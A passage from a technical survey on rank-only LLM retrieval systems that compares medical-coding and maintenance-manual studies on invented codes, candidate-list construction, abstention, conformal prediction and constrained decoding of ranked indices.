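In all these cases, the technician at least gets a list of genuine tasks. Ha and colleagues built a system for the Cessna 172 manual that shows what can happen when a model writes the answer instead. Their retriever missed the page on removing a radio antenna and returned five others, one of which had a diagram of the antenna. From these, GPT-4.1 wrote a five-step removal procedure. It left out the manual's first step, turning off the master switch, and put disconnecting the cable before removing the screws, which reverses the manual's order. The same retrieval failure in Jo's system would have produced a list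 of wrong titles, which a technician would be more likely to notice.

Newer systems still generate answers. In *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026), a model writes an answer from an engine manual, and ordinary code then searches the answer for a section or task name to suggest the right tools. The list of tools was incomplete in two of eight tests, which Ha and Islam attribute to answers that did not name the section or task consistently. If the model had returned a section or task number from a fixed list, the code would not have had to look for a name in prose.

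### Previews and the certified page

Jo used a vision-language model, Qwen 2.5-VL-72B, to extract the preview text from PDF manuals. In a test on 20 manuals for the A320 family and 20 for the Boeing 737 family, the average character error rate was 1.85% (1.14% for the A320 and 2.57% for the 737). Jo considers the extracted text dependable enough to need only light editing, and it is probably accurate enough to help a technician recognise a task. But at that rate, a page of 2,000 characters would contain about 37 errors. Jo does not report what kinds of errors these were, and one wrong digit in a torque value or part number could be serious.

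Unusual text can also cause errors elsewhere on the page. When Lee and colleagues altered about 5% of the characters in English documents, Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller model from the same family as Jo's, made up to 7.3 times as many errors in the unaltered words. Unusual part numbers in a manual could have the same effect.

The evidence for the ranked list is also incomplete, because Jo does not report how often the ranker's output was invalid. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the published scores come from the fallback instead of the model.

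Aviation rules require technicians to work from the certified manual, so they have to open the official page before starting the task, however good the previews are.

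## Choosing medical codes from a list instead of writing them

Medical coding means translating a patient's record into standard codes. For example, the code for fever in the second edition of the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2) is A03. Hospitals use codes for billing, and researchers use them to study diseases. Coding is a good test of rank-only designs because codes are short and every valid code is on a published list. A program can therefore count invented codes exactly, and researchers can give a model the same task with and without a list of candidates.

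### Codes written from memory

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code hospital discharge summaries in SNOMED CT, a very large vocabulary of clinical concepts. When the models wrote codes from memory, 11% to 19% of the codes did not exist in the edition the researchers used. The share was higher, 19% to 55%, when each distinct code was counted only once, because most of the invented codes appeared only a few times.

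Nearly all of these codes broke SNOMED CT's own format rules, usually because the last digit was wrong. That digit is a checksum of the others, so simple arithmetic would expose the error. A few were real codes from the wrong place, such as additions made by the UK's National Health Service. Common blood-test abbreviations such as MCV and RDW caused some of the most trouble, and a concept's rarity had almost no correlation with whether the models invented a code for it.

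Models make the same error with other vocabularies. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, GPT-4o described images of patients with 117 terms that were supposed to come from a standard list of physical abnormalities. It gave 57% of the terms the wrong identifier, and 34% were not on the list. Extra training may not fix this. In *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding*, a model trained on dental codes still wrote plausible codes that do not exist, such as "CDT-K0409".

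Born and colleagues also had their three models choose each code from five candidates. GPT-5.2 invented no codes, and each Claude model invented one. The models returned codes instead of indices, and evidently no validator checked that each code was among the candidates, or it would have caught both invented codes. SNOMED CT had withdrawn about 0.6% of the distinct codes, compared with 4% to 5% when the models wrote codes from memory. The withdrawn codes probably came from the candidate list, which would mean that the collection was out of date.

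### The ICPC-2 benchmark

*Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models on this task. It uses 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions that people had typed into a search engine for ICPC-2 codes, and experienced coders marked the right codes for each. ICPC-2 has about 1,300 categories, but the search covered 73,563 labelled concepts, including colloquial terms and acronyms. An embedding model retrieved between 10 and 200 results per query, and each of 33 LLMs chose from them. The prompt asked for one code, or an empty answer if no result was good enough.

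The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of right codes chosen, and FP is the number of wrong ones. FN is the number of queries for which the model gave no code although a right one was on its list. A wrong choice counts only once, as an FP, so F1 is higher than the share of queries answered correctly. For example, always taking the first search result scored 0.804 but was right for only 294 of 437 queries (67%).

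GPT-4o scored 0.427 without search results. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.874 when choosing from 100 results. Search alone accounted for about 84% of the gain between those two scores, since the first search result scored 0.804 with no LLM choosing. At their best list length, 28 of the 33 models beat the first result, but by no more than 0.07. The other five had 7 billion parameters or fewer.

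GPT-4o is the only model the researchers tested both with and without search. The study's preprint, *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025), reports an F1 of 0.760 to 0.807 with search results, depending on the length of the list. That is 0.33 to 0.38 higher than without search, although the journal article reports a gain of 0.27 to 0.31. Either way, GPT-4o seems to have done no better than the first search result.

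F1 hides an important difference, however. The preprint also reports how often each model was right when it gave a code, and how often it withheld a code that it should have given. From these figures we can work out what happened to the 437 queries:

| Method | Right code | Wrong code | No code, though the list had a right one | No code, and the list had no right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search result | 294 | 143 | 0 | 0 |
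| GPT-4o, 100 results | 280 | 67 | 67 | 23 |
| GPT-4.5, 100 results | 325 | 74 | 20 | 18 |

GPT-4.5 found only 31 more correct codes than the search engine, but it gave 69 fewer wrong ones. GPT-4o found slightly fewer correct codes than the search engine and gave less than half as many wrong ones. If a wrong code does more harm than a blank, GPT-4o was clearly better than the first search result, even though their F1 scores were almost identical.

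Invented codes fell close to zero in most models, and most models chose only codes on their list. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that the search results in the prompt caused this, but they did not test it. Born and colleagues' results make that explanation likely.

### Where the wrong codes came from

For 16% of the queries, none of the first 10 search results had a correct code. With 200 results, the share was still 13%. Better search could not have fixed all of these cases, because some queries were too vague to have a correct code. One was just "inguinal", meaning "of the groin". For another query, about irregular use of a medicine, the coders identified a correct code, but the thesaurus behind the search had no entry for it.

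De Almeida and colleagues divided the wrong choices into three groups:

- In 49%, a right code was on the list but the model chose another.
- In 35%, the query was too vague for any code to fit.
- In 16%, a right code existed but the search had not retrieved it.

These figures appear in a discussion of the model DeepSeek-R1, and it is unclear whether they cover the other models. In the last two groups, which make up 51% of the wrong choices, the model should have abstained. The prompt allowed models to abstain, but they rarely did. More than 50 queries had no right code among their 100 results, and GPT-4.5 left only 18 of those queries blank. Some models chose a code for unintelligible text.

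Some of the choices scored as wrong may have been right. For "uso de droga" (drug use), the coders had accepted only one of two reasonable codes, a mistake that came to light through DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. But the scoring is lenient in one respect. ICPC-2 has separate codes for chest pain from the heart, the muscles and the lungs, and another for chest pain of unknown origin. All four can count as right for the query "chest pain", although at most one should go into a particular patient's record. The queries came without patient notes, so the benchmark could not test that choice.

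Very small models often failed to give their choice in the required format. Llama 3.2 1B, with about a billion parameters, used the format in only 1.5% of its responses, while every model above 4 billion parameters used it in at least 93.9%. When asked for the code for deafness, the 1B model wrote a short essay saying that conductive deafness affects a person's ability to drive, apparently because the Portuguese word "condução" can mean both conduction and driving.

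All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and each answered every query only once, with one simple prompt. With 437 queries, small differences between the leading models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

### Codes that do not exist and codes that do not apply

Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, counted two kinds of false code separately. GPT-5 read 100 reports of operations on meningiomas, which are tumours of the membranes around the brain, and wrote the German procedure codes for each. "Nonsense" codes did not exist. "Misuse" codes existed but did not match the operation. The researchers tried five versions of the task:

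| Material given to GPT-5 | Reports coded correctly | False codes of both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 |
| Official catalogue of codes | 44 | 51 |
| Rules for coding these operations | 79 | 8 |
| Example phrases from 50 other reports | 70 | 2 |
| All three | 86 | 6 |

Across the five versions, GPT-5 wrote 94 nonexistent and 78 misapplied codes, an average of 18.8 and 15.6 per 100 reports. A closed list would have blocked all the nonexistent codes but none of the misapplied ones. It might have led to more misapplied codes, because a model that can't invent a code may pick a real but unsuitable one instead.

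GPT-5 could still write anything when given the 662-page catalogue, so the catalogue did not work as a closed list. It halved the number of false codes but did not increase the number of correctly coded reports. The rules helped much more because they explained when each code applies. A rank-only system could put such rules in its prompt without weakening its guarantee. But Lehmann and colleagues tested only one type of operation at one hospital. Their figures also contain an error, since they report 44 correct and 66 incorrect reports out of 100 for the first two versions.

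*Hybrid-Code v2 (2025)* makes the same distinction for ICD-10, the International Classification of Diseases. It proves that rejecting every code outside the official codebook eliminates nonexistent codes, whatever the model outputs. Checking against the codebook cannot eliminate misapplied codes, because the codebook contains no information about the patient.

Misapplied codes can be serious, and they would pass a check against the codebook. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models (2025)*, a model mistook an ordinary haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a test used to diagnose diabetes, and gave the patient a diabetes code. Models also coded a patient's difficulty walking as a separate problem when the record already had a code for the displaced disc that explained it. In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*,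 a list of codes and definitions made a Llama model much more accurate, but the model then read too much into the notes and inferred a cough from "congested respirations".

A model can still make this kind of error when it only answers yes or no. In *Ontology- and LLM-based data harmonization for federated learning in healthcare*, Kokash, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrieved up to three standard terms for each of 512 descriptions of pregnancy outcomes, and GPT-4o accepted or rejected each term. It agreed with a medical expert on 1,285 of 1,401 pairs of descriptions and terms (92%). In 98 of the 116 disagreements, GPT-4o accepted a term that the expert rejected. Most of these terms were merely too specific, but 27 referred to a different disease.

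The model wrongly matched "APGAR score minute 1", a check of a newborn's condition one minute after birth with no result given, with "10 min APGAR score of 1", which is a very poor result after ten minutes. It also confused the treatment of NAS, which is drug withdrawal in newborns, with nasal congestion. When the researchers started from ICD-10 codes instead, agreement with the expert was 78% or 91%, depending on how they retrieved the candidates. Only one expert judged the pairs, so some of the disagreements may be the expert's errors.

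### How much the model adds to search

Search also accounted for most of the accuracy in a study of 200 Thai medical documents by Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents using systematized nomenclature of medicine*. Their system found clinical terms in each document, retrieved 20 SNOMED CT concepts per term and ordered them with a small ranking model. Having GPT-4.1 choose from the top five, instead of taking the first, raised F1 from 0.386 to 0.397 but more than tripled the cost, from 1.9 to 6.3 US cents per document.

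During development, the right concept came first for 60% of terms and was in the top five for 81%, so better choices could have improved the results. The low F1 scores also include errors that no choice could fix, such as marking the wrong words in the document. Some terms, such as "croup score", had no specific SNOMED CT concept, so the right answer could not be on the list.

Accuracy was also poor when Born and colleagues had models choose from five candidates, with an F1 of only 0.19 to 0.23. The method can probably do better than this, because they did not try to optimize the search. They also work for a company that sells a rival coding system, and they used that system to relabel the test documents, which they acknowledge favours their product. The relabelling does not affect their counts of nonexistent codes, which depend only on SNOMED CT.

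Newer models may need a list less. Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026), in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, tested several methods on 1,511 short diagnoses in Russian:

| Method | Right code |
|---|---|
| First candidate from a trained classifier | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B choosing from ten candidates | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol writing the code from memory | 81.0% |
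| Combined system that uses Qwen for 32% of diagnoses | 83.2% |

GPT-5.6-Sol was slightly more accurate from memory than Qwen was with a list. The comparison is not quite fair because GPT-5.6-Sol is probably the stronger model. The task was also easier than SNOMED CT coding because it required only the first three characters of each ICD-10 code, such as J02. Even so, GPT-4o's very low score from memory on ICPC-2 is no longer a good guide to what the best models can do.

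The right code was among the ten candidates for 93.1% of the diagnoses. Qwen therefore failed on about 7% of the diagnoses because the right code wasn't on the list, and on another 12.6% because it chose the wrong code or gave an unusable answer. The combined system did better by calling Qwen only when another program predicted that it would help, and otherwise using a simpler ranking program. This suggests that Qwen sometimes replaced a right first candidate with a wrong one.

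If models keep improving, accuracy will become a weaker reason to make them choose codes from a list. The list will still be useful for preventing nonexistent codes, because even a very accurate model can occasionally invent one.

### A fallback that allows invention again

Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, describe a German system called PIGEON, which extracts diagnoses, procedures and medicines from discharge letters. It assigns codes in four steps:

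1. A specially trained model reads the letter and writes the name and code of each item.
2. A search finds the ten catalogue entries whose embeddings are most similar to the name.
3. If the best similarity is at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, a smaller model picks a code to replace the one from step 1.
4. If the best similarity is below 0.9, the system keeps the code from step 1.

This correction raised F1 on synthetic letters from 0.731 to 0.867 for full diagnosis codes and from 0.635 to 0.730 for procedure codes. Clinicians and a medical student checked the system's output for 30 real letters and judged 78.9% of the main diagnoses and 61.3% of the procedures correct.

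Step 4 is meant to avoid replacing a good code with a poor candidate, and it may well improve average accuracy, but it also removes the guarantee. A low similarity means the search found no close match, perhaps because the letter used an unusual name or abbreviation. The system therefore uses a code that a model wrote from memory in the cases that are hardest for the search. The published scores combine both routes, so we can't tell how many codes came from step 4 or how many of those were invented.

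A smaller weakness is that step 3 relies on a prompt to keep the model within the ten candidates or the wider catalogue, and a prompt cannot enforce that.

A simple way to fix both problems is to check every final code against the current catalogue and reject any that is missing. This can't reduce accuracy, because a code that does not exist is never right. The check would still let through a real code that the model guessed wrongly. When the search finds no close match, it would be safer to leave the code blank and show the ten candidates to a human coder.

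## Building the candidate list and handling missing answers

A ranker can choose only from the candidates it receives, so many failures begin before it runs. Developers can prevent some of them by building the list in five steps:

1. Fix the approved collection and record its revision date.
2. Remove items that do not apply to the user's aircraft, patient or jurisdiction.
3. Decide which text to search and which text to give the ranker.
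4. Search with both keywords and embeddings.
5. Set the number of candidates.

Even a well-built list will sometimes lack the right item, so the system needs a way to abstain by reporting that no candidate fits the query.

### From the collection to the candidates

The approved collection should be a dated snapshot that stores each item's permanent number, revision and applicability. When the publisher issues a revision, software should build a complete new search index and switch to it in one step. If it replaced items one at a time, a search during the update could return a mix of old and new procedures.

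Test queries need a revision date too, because the right answer can change. *It's All About the Confidence* (Santini, van Erp and Alam, 2026) describes a system that matches names in historical texts to entries in Wikidata, a public database. The researchers examined 100 of the system's apparent errors and found that 18 were correct answers. Many of the 18 were names that annotators had marked as missing from Wikidata, and the researchers attribute these mismatches to later updates of the database.

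Next, fixed rules remove items that do not apply. A technician picks the aircraft's registration number from a menu, and software keeps only the tasks listed for that aircraft. A hospital can separate adult from child doses in the same way, and a law firm can separate jurisdictions. Search scores are a poor substitute for such rules. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested 11 retrievers on 28 datasets and found that the neural retrievers consistently gave high scores to documents that were on the right subject but broke a logical or time condition in the query. A task for a different version of the aircraft's brake would be a similar case.

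The filter should run before the search. If 40 of 50 retrieved tasks were for other aircraft, filtering afterwards would leave the ranker with only ten. But a filter can remove the right item if the applicability data are wrong. Santini and colleagues see this risk in an earlier system that filtered candidates using Wikidata. Developers should therefore measure retrieval recall after filtering, and have a person check any item that has no applicability data.

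The choice of text affects the retriever and the ranker differently. Jo's aircraft system searches only titles because they are short and stable, but a user who describes a symptom may use words that appear only in the procedure. The full text contains those words, but it also mentions many other parts in passing. A reasonable compromise is to index the title and each section separately and have every match lead to the whole task.

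The ranker also does better when it sees more than titles. In *LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026), models chose the index of the database entry that a phrase referred to, usually from ten candidates. On text from fan websites, the best model chose correctly 83.1% of the time when it had each entry's name and a short description, and 72.9% with names alone. Accuracy fell by about as much for two other models when the descriptions were removed. For document ranking, software can copy a short excerpt directly from the approved text to serve as the description.

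Keyword search complements embeddings because it is good at finding exact part numbers and abbreviations. But when Haffoudhi and colleagues matched phrases about job skills to a European list of skills, embedding search achieved 95.6% retrieval recall with 64 candidates, while BM25, a keyword search method, achieved 80.8% with 200. Few of those phrases, however, would have contained anything like a part number.

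A common way to combine two searches is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each item the score

1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + embedding rank)

An item ranked fifth in both searches scores 0.031, while an item ranked first in one search and thirtieth in the other scores 0.028, so the formula favours items that both searches rank fairly high. If exact part numbers matter, it may be safer to take the top 25 from each search, so that a perfect keyword match always reaches the ranker.

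Longer candidate lists raise recall, but with diminishing returns. Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, searched 5,183 scientific documents for evidence on 300 claims. Going from 50 candidates to 100 raised recall from 87.4% to 89.7% and doubled the computation needed for scoring. With the better of two rankers, the average share of relevant documents that reached the top five rose only from 82.6% to 83.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jo's aircraft system also gained very little beyond 40 candidates.

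Tatar and Şener scored each document separately, but long lists can do more harm when a model compares all the candidates in one prompt. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026), which included medical diagnosis tasks, accuracy fell steadily as the number of options rose from 5 to 160. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text to a short list had a much smaller effect, so prompt length does not explain most of the loss. Splitting 160 options into small groups and comparing the winners improved one small model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

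Haffoudhi and colleagues found that overall accuracy peaked at around ten candidates. They used a small ranking model to cut the list to that length. The shorter list kept 98% of the right entries the search had found on one subject, but only 63% on scientific acronyms. Fifty candidates is a sensible starting point for a capable model, and developers should then compare several lengths on their own queries.

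### How search and ranking errors combine

Suppose that the right item is among the 50 candidates for 95% of 1,000 queries, and that the ranker puts 96% of those items in the top five. Then:

Hit@5 = 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912

So 912 queries succeed. In 38, the right item is on the list but too low, and the other 50 cannot succeed. Improving either stage by two percentage points gives almost the same gain:

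| | Right item in top five | Right item ranked too low | Right item not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 95%, ranking 96% | 912 | 38 | 50 |
| Recall 97%, ranking 96% | 931 | 39 | 30 |
| Recall 95%, ranking 98% | 931 | 19 | 50 |
| Recall 97%, ranking 98% | 951 | 19 | 30 |

One extra point of recall adds 0.96 points of Hit@5, and one extra point of ranking accuracy adds 0.95, because the two rates are similar. If recall were only 70%, an extra point of ranking accuracy would add just 0.70, and in that case the developer should work on the search first.

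The calculation assumes that the ranker does equally well on the extra items a better search finds, but those items are often harder to recognise. In Tatar and Şener's experiment, top-five recall was 94.6% of candidate recall with 50 candidates but 92.7% with 100, which is why so little of the improvement reached the top five.

Wang (2026) proves in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* that retrieval recall limits nDCG and many other ranking measures, just as it limits Hit@k. The limit depends on how many candidates the ranker receives. If the retriever returns 100 but the prompt has room for only 30, the limit is the recall of those 30.

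Published scores often exclude queries for which the candidate list contains no right answer. *Re³Rank* (2026) excludes every question for which none of the 50 candidates is relevant. Haffoudhi and colleagues report 83.1%, but only for phrases whose right entry was among the candidates. Recall was 68%, so the system was right for roughly 57% of all phrases. The drop was much larger in Wang's study of product recommendations, where nDCG fell by 92% to 95% when the right product was no longer guaranteed to be on the list. Document search usually has far higher recall than product recommendation, but a buyer comparing rankers should still ask which queries the score covers.

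### When the right item is missing

Suppose an infusion pump has a fault that no approved task covers. A ranker that has to return five tasks will return five wrong ones, and the screen will look the same as after a successful search. The technician may then carry out the task that sounds closest. In the example above, 50 of the 1,000 queries would return only wrong tasks.

When the retrieved documents don't contain the answer, better ranking can make a wrong answer more likely, because it puts the most plausible wrong items first. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) tested this with 209 trick questions about stored conversations, where the right response was to say that the conversation did not mention the matter. With three passages straight from a similarity search, the answering model abstained correctly on 63.6% of the questions, compared with 48.8% when an LLM had reranked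 the passages. With 20 passages, reranking instead raised correct abstentions from 47.8% to 53.1%, so the harm may be limited to short lists.

#### A "none of these" option

The simplest way to handle a missing answer is to add a line such as "0. None of the candidates" to the prompt. The validator must then accept 0 on its own, and software must turn it into a fixed message.

Models tend to underuse this option, as they did in medical coding. In the job-skills test by Haffoudhi and colleagues, 813 of 1,824 phrases had no matching entry. Three models correctly answered "none" for between 5% and 39% of these, depending on the model and the search method. All three did better with candidates from BM25 than from the embedding search, perhaps because BM25's wrong candidates looked less plausible. Always answering "none" would have been right for 44.6% of all phrases, more than the best system's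 39.4%.

Larger models also struggle when the right answer is missing. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right answer in 68 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better. Developers can run the same test on their own ranker by removing the right item from each list of candidates.

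#### A second yes-or-no check

Another remedy is to ask separately whether any candidate fits. Santini and colleagues did this before asking the model to choose, and compared it with a single prompt that allowed an empty answer. The results depended on how often the right entry was missing:

| Texts | Names with no entry | F1, single prompt | F1, separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| French newspapers (NewsEye) | 43.4% | 0.593 | 0.647 |
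| German newspapers (NewsEye) | 43.4% | 0.488 | 0.556 |
| French commentaries on classical texts | 2.4% | 0.635 | 0.570 |
| German commentaries on classical texts | 2.4% | 0.521 | 0.485 |

The percentages of missing entries cover all the languages in each collection. The check helped where many entries were missing, because with the single prompt the model picked an existing candidate too often. The check rejected too many good matches where few entries were missing. Even with the check, the model used for Swedish identified only 18% of the names that had no entry as missing.

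When few queries lack a right candidate, a check for those cases can withhold more good lists than bad ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 queries have no right candidate, and that the check catches 80% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the other 950. It prevents 40 misleading lists but withholds about 48 that contained the right item. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong task does and how easily the user can still reach the withheld list.

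The check can also examine one candidate at a time, starting with the top result. Its prompt should distinguish a document that answers the query from one that is only on the same subject. The prompt in *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026) does this by defining a passage as irrelevant if it "seems related to the query but does not answer it".

#### A score threshold

A third approach is to abstain when the top search result scores too low. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tax system that does this using similarity scores. The method is fast and easy to explain, but Holdcroft and colleagues found that the top score is a poor guide to whether a search succeeded when the query contains conditions. They measured how often a successful search scored higher than a failed one, where 50% is no better than chance. For queries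 that required logical reasoning, the figure was between 52% and 61% for every retriever.

The gap between the top score and the 25th predicted correct answers better than the top score alone. In a successful search, the right document tends to score well above the rest, while in a failed one many documents have similar scores. When a model answered only the 10% of reasoning questions with the largest gaps, it was right 74.1% of the time, compared with 65.8% when it chose questions by top score and 63.5% when it answered everything. The gap takes almost no extra computation, but about a quarter of the selected answers were still wrong.

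Other experiments show how many questions a system must leave unanswered to reduce its errors. In *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 cut one model's error rate from 27.1% to 21.0%, while the share of questions it answered fell from 84.0% to 74.3%. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) combined several signals from the search and reduced wrong answers from 39.5% to 20.6%, but the system answered only half the questions.

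A threshold may also fail on new material. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a threshold set on one collection of trivia questions and applied to another scored worse than never answering. Some rankers' scores are also too coarse for a threshold to work. One of the two rankers that Tatar and Şener tested gave a score of exactly zero to 78% of the documents in its lists of 50, and no threshold can separate documents with the same score.

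### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a guessed threshold with one calculated from past queries. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply it to passages that support or contradict a claim. For a ranker that gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1, the procedure is:

1. Collect n calibration queries for which the right item is among the candidates.
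2. For each query, compute 1 − s for the right item. If several items are right, use the one with the highest score.
3. Sort the n results from smallest to largest and take number k as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the error rate the developer will accept.
4. For each new query, display every candidate for which 1 − s is no greater than the threshold.

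If k is greater than n, there are too few calibration queries, and the system must display all the candidates.

The displayed set then contains a right item with probability at least 1 − α, if the candidates include one. This is because, if the new query is like the calibration queries, its value of 1 − s is equally likely to fall anywhere among theirs, so the chance that it is one of the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds even if the ranker is poor, although the lists will be longer.

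The hospital's retriever found the right task for 180 of its 200 test queries. With α = 0.1, k is 181 × 0.9 = 162.9, rounded up to 163. If the 163rd value is 0.7, the screen shows every task with a score of at least 0.3. The 90% guarantee applies only when the retriever has found the right task, which it does for about 90% of queries, so the guarantee over all queries is about 81%.

A listwise ranker returns an order without scores. The developer can use the right item's position in place of 1 − s, but the procedure then gives the same number of items to display for every query, so the system would never abstain. The developer can instead ask the model several times and measure how well its answers agree. *LLM-Confidence Reranker* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses this signal to improve rankings.

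In Jenkins and Cardei's main test, with 2,000 calibration claims and a target of 90%, the displayed set included a supporting passage for 92.1% of the claims that had one. The set contained 3.3 passages on average, compared with 4.9 for a target of 95%. With a weaker scoring model, coverage was still 87.7%, but the average set grew to 6.7 passages.

The guarantee depends on new queries resembling the calibration set. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the queries doesn't depend on their order. A new aircraft type or a group of trainees could violate it. When Jenkins and Cardei calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, coverage fell to 77.9% against the target of 90%. Recalibrating on recent queries takes little effort once someone has labelled the right answers. The guarantee also applies only on average, so coverage can exceed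 90% for common queries and fall far below it for rare ones. Setting separate thresholds for different groups of documents reduced this problem in one of their tests, raising coverage from 83.3% to 86.9%.

Conformal prediction does not guarantee that the system will abstain when the right item is missing. It can abstain if no candidate meets the threshold, but a plausible wrong item may well meet it. In a small live-search trial by Jenkins and Cardei, the system did not abstain on any of the 142 claims for which the retrieved passages contained no relevant evidence. A rank-only design therefore still needs a "none" option or a separate check, tested on queries with no right answer.

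### What the user should see

A hospital technician might see this when the system abstains:

```
No matching task found in this search.
An approved task may still exist.

Pump model: P2      Collection revised: 1 November 2026

> Change the search words
> Check the pump model
> Browse all tasks for this pump
> Contact technical support
> Show the nearest tasks (not confirmed as matches)
```

The wording is fixed, and software fills in the pump model and revision date from its own records. The second line is necessary because the system has examined only the candidates. The retriever may have missed the right task, or the filter may have removed it because the technician chose the wrong pump. Showing the model and revision lets the technician notice a wrong choice of pump.

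Some abstentions will be wrong, so the nearest tasks should stay available, but the technician should have to click to see them. If they appeared immediately in the usual format, a hurried technician might mistake the first one for a recommendation. A technical failure needs a different message, such as "Ranking unavailable: tasks appear in search order", because the failure is not evidence about whether a suitable task exists.

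When the system finds several plausible tasks, it can show what distinguishes them. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) gives a medical example in which a conformal set contained three possible breast cancer subtypes. The set showed that the tumour's HER2 status, which affects treatment, was uncertain and needed another test. Across four tasks, such sets contained the right label in 79.7% of cases where the model's first choice was wrong. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no settled account of how people should best use these sets. For pump tasks, approved text beside each title could state the symptom that task covers, so the technician could check for it on the pump.

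The software should also record every abstention with its query, filter settings and candidates. If technicians keep searching for the same fault without success, a reviewer can use these records to find out whether the search missed an existing task or the hospital needs to write one.

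## Getting valid indices from the model

The ranker has to return the candidates' indices in a form that software can use. The validator ensures that a malformed output cannot put invented text on the screen. But whenever the validator rejects an output, the user either waits for another attempt or gets a list that the model did not rank.

Developers can enforce the format in four ways, from weakest to strongest:

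1. Ask for it in the prompt.
2. Supply a JSON schema, which is a formal description of the output, and have the model service enforce it by constrained decoding.
3. Apply a token mask that also removes each index once the model has used it.
4. Read the order from the model's scores for the index tokens, without generating a list.

### One decoding step

Suppose that the hospital's ranker has five candidates, has written `[3,` and now needs a second index. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding and masks set some of these to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. With invented numbers, the step might look like this:

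| Next token | Prompt only | Schema | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| because | 40% | blocked | blocked |
| 3 | 24% | 40% | blocked |
| 1 | 18% | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 9% | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | 3% | 5% | 8% |

If the software always takes the most probable token, the prompt alone produces "because", and the output is no longer a list. The schema allows only numbers from 1 to 5 at this point, which keeps the list well formed, but the model repeats 3. With the mask, it picks 1.

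Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Permutation Diffusion LLMs*, use such a mask when a model ranks products. At each position i, the software chooses

yᵢ = the index v with the highest p(v | prompt, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), among those not in {y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁}

After n steps, every candidate appears exactly once.

The fourth method uses only the probabilities the model assigns to the five indices at the first position. If these are 55% for 3, 25% for 1, 10% for 5, 6% for 2 and 4% for 4, sorting them gives the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. Ordinary code writes the list, so it cannot be malformed. *DiffuRank* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method called FIRST that works this way, and says such methods are faster without ranking worse.

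One drawback is that the first position is only for the best candidate, so its probabilities may be a poor guide to whether task 2 should come above task 4. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues' software includes a model with extra training to make its first-token scores reflect the whole order. Liu and colleagues tested another approach, in which the model fills a separate blank for each candidate with 1 for relevant or 0 for irrelevant, and the candidates are sorted by the probability of 1. Both approaches need access to the model's token scores, which can also be used for conformal prediction.

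The wording of the prompt matters however valid indices are enforced, because blocking tokens does not explain the task to the model. Manuals often contain bracketed numbers, such as references to figures, and a model could confuse these with indices. To avoid this confusion, Pradeep, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2023), in *RankZephyr*, changed "[3]" to "(3)" inside the passages in the prompt. An example of the output format can also suggest a ranking. The prompt in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* always uses the same arbitrary example, which counts up from 3 and puts 1 and 2 at the end.

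### Why a schema does not prevent repeats

A service that enforces a schema first compiles it into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next. To forbid repeats, the grammar would have to keep track of which indices the model has already used. Writing out every permutation of 20 candidates would take 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, alternatives. The grammar can merge all those that have used the same indices in a different order, but each index is still either used or unused, which leaves 2ⁿ cases:

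| Candidates | Cases in the grammar | Entries in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 20 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 50 |

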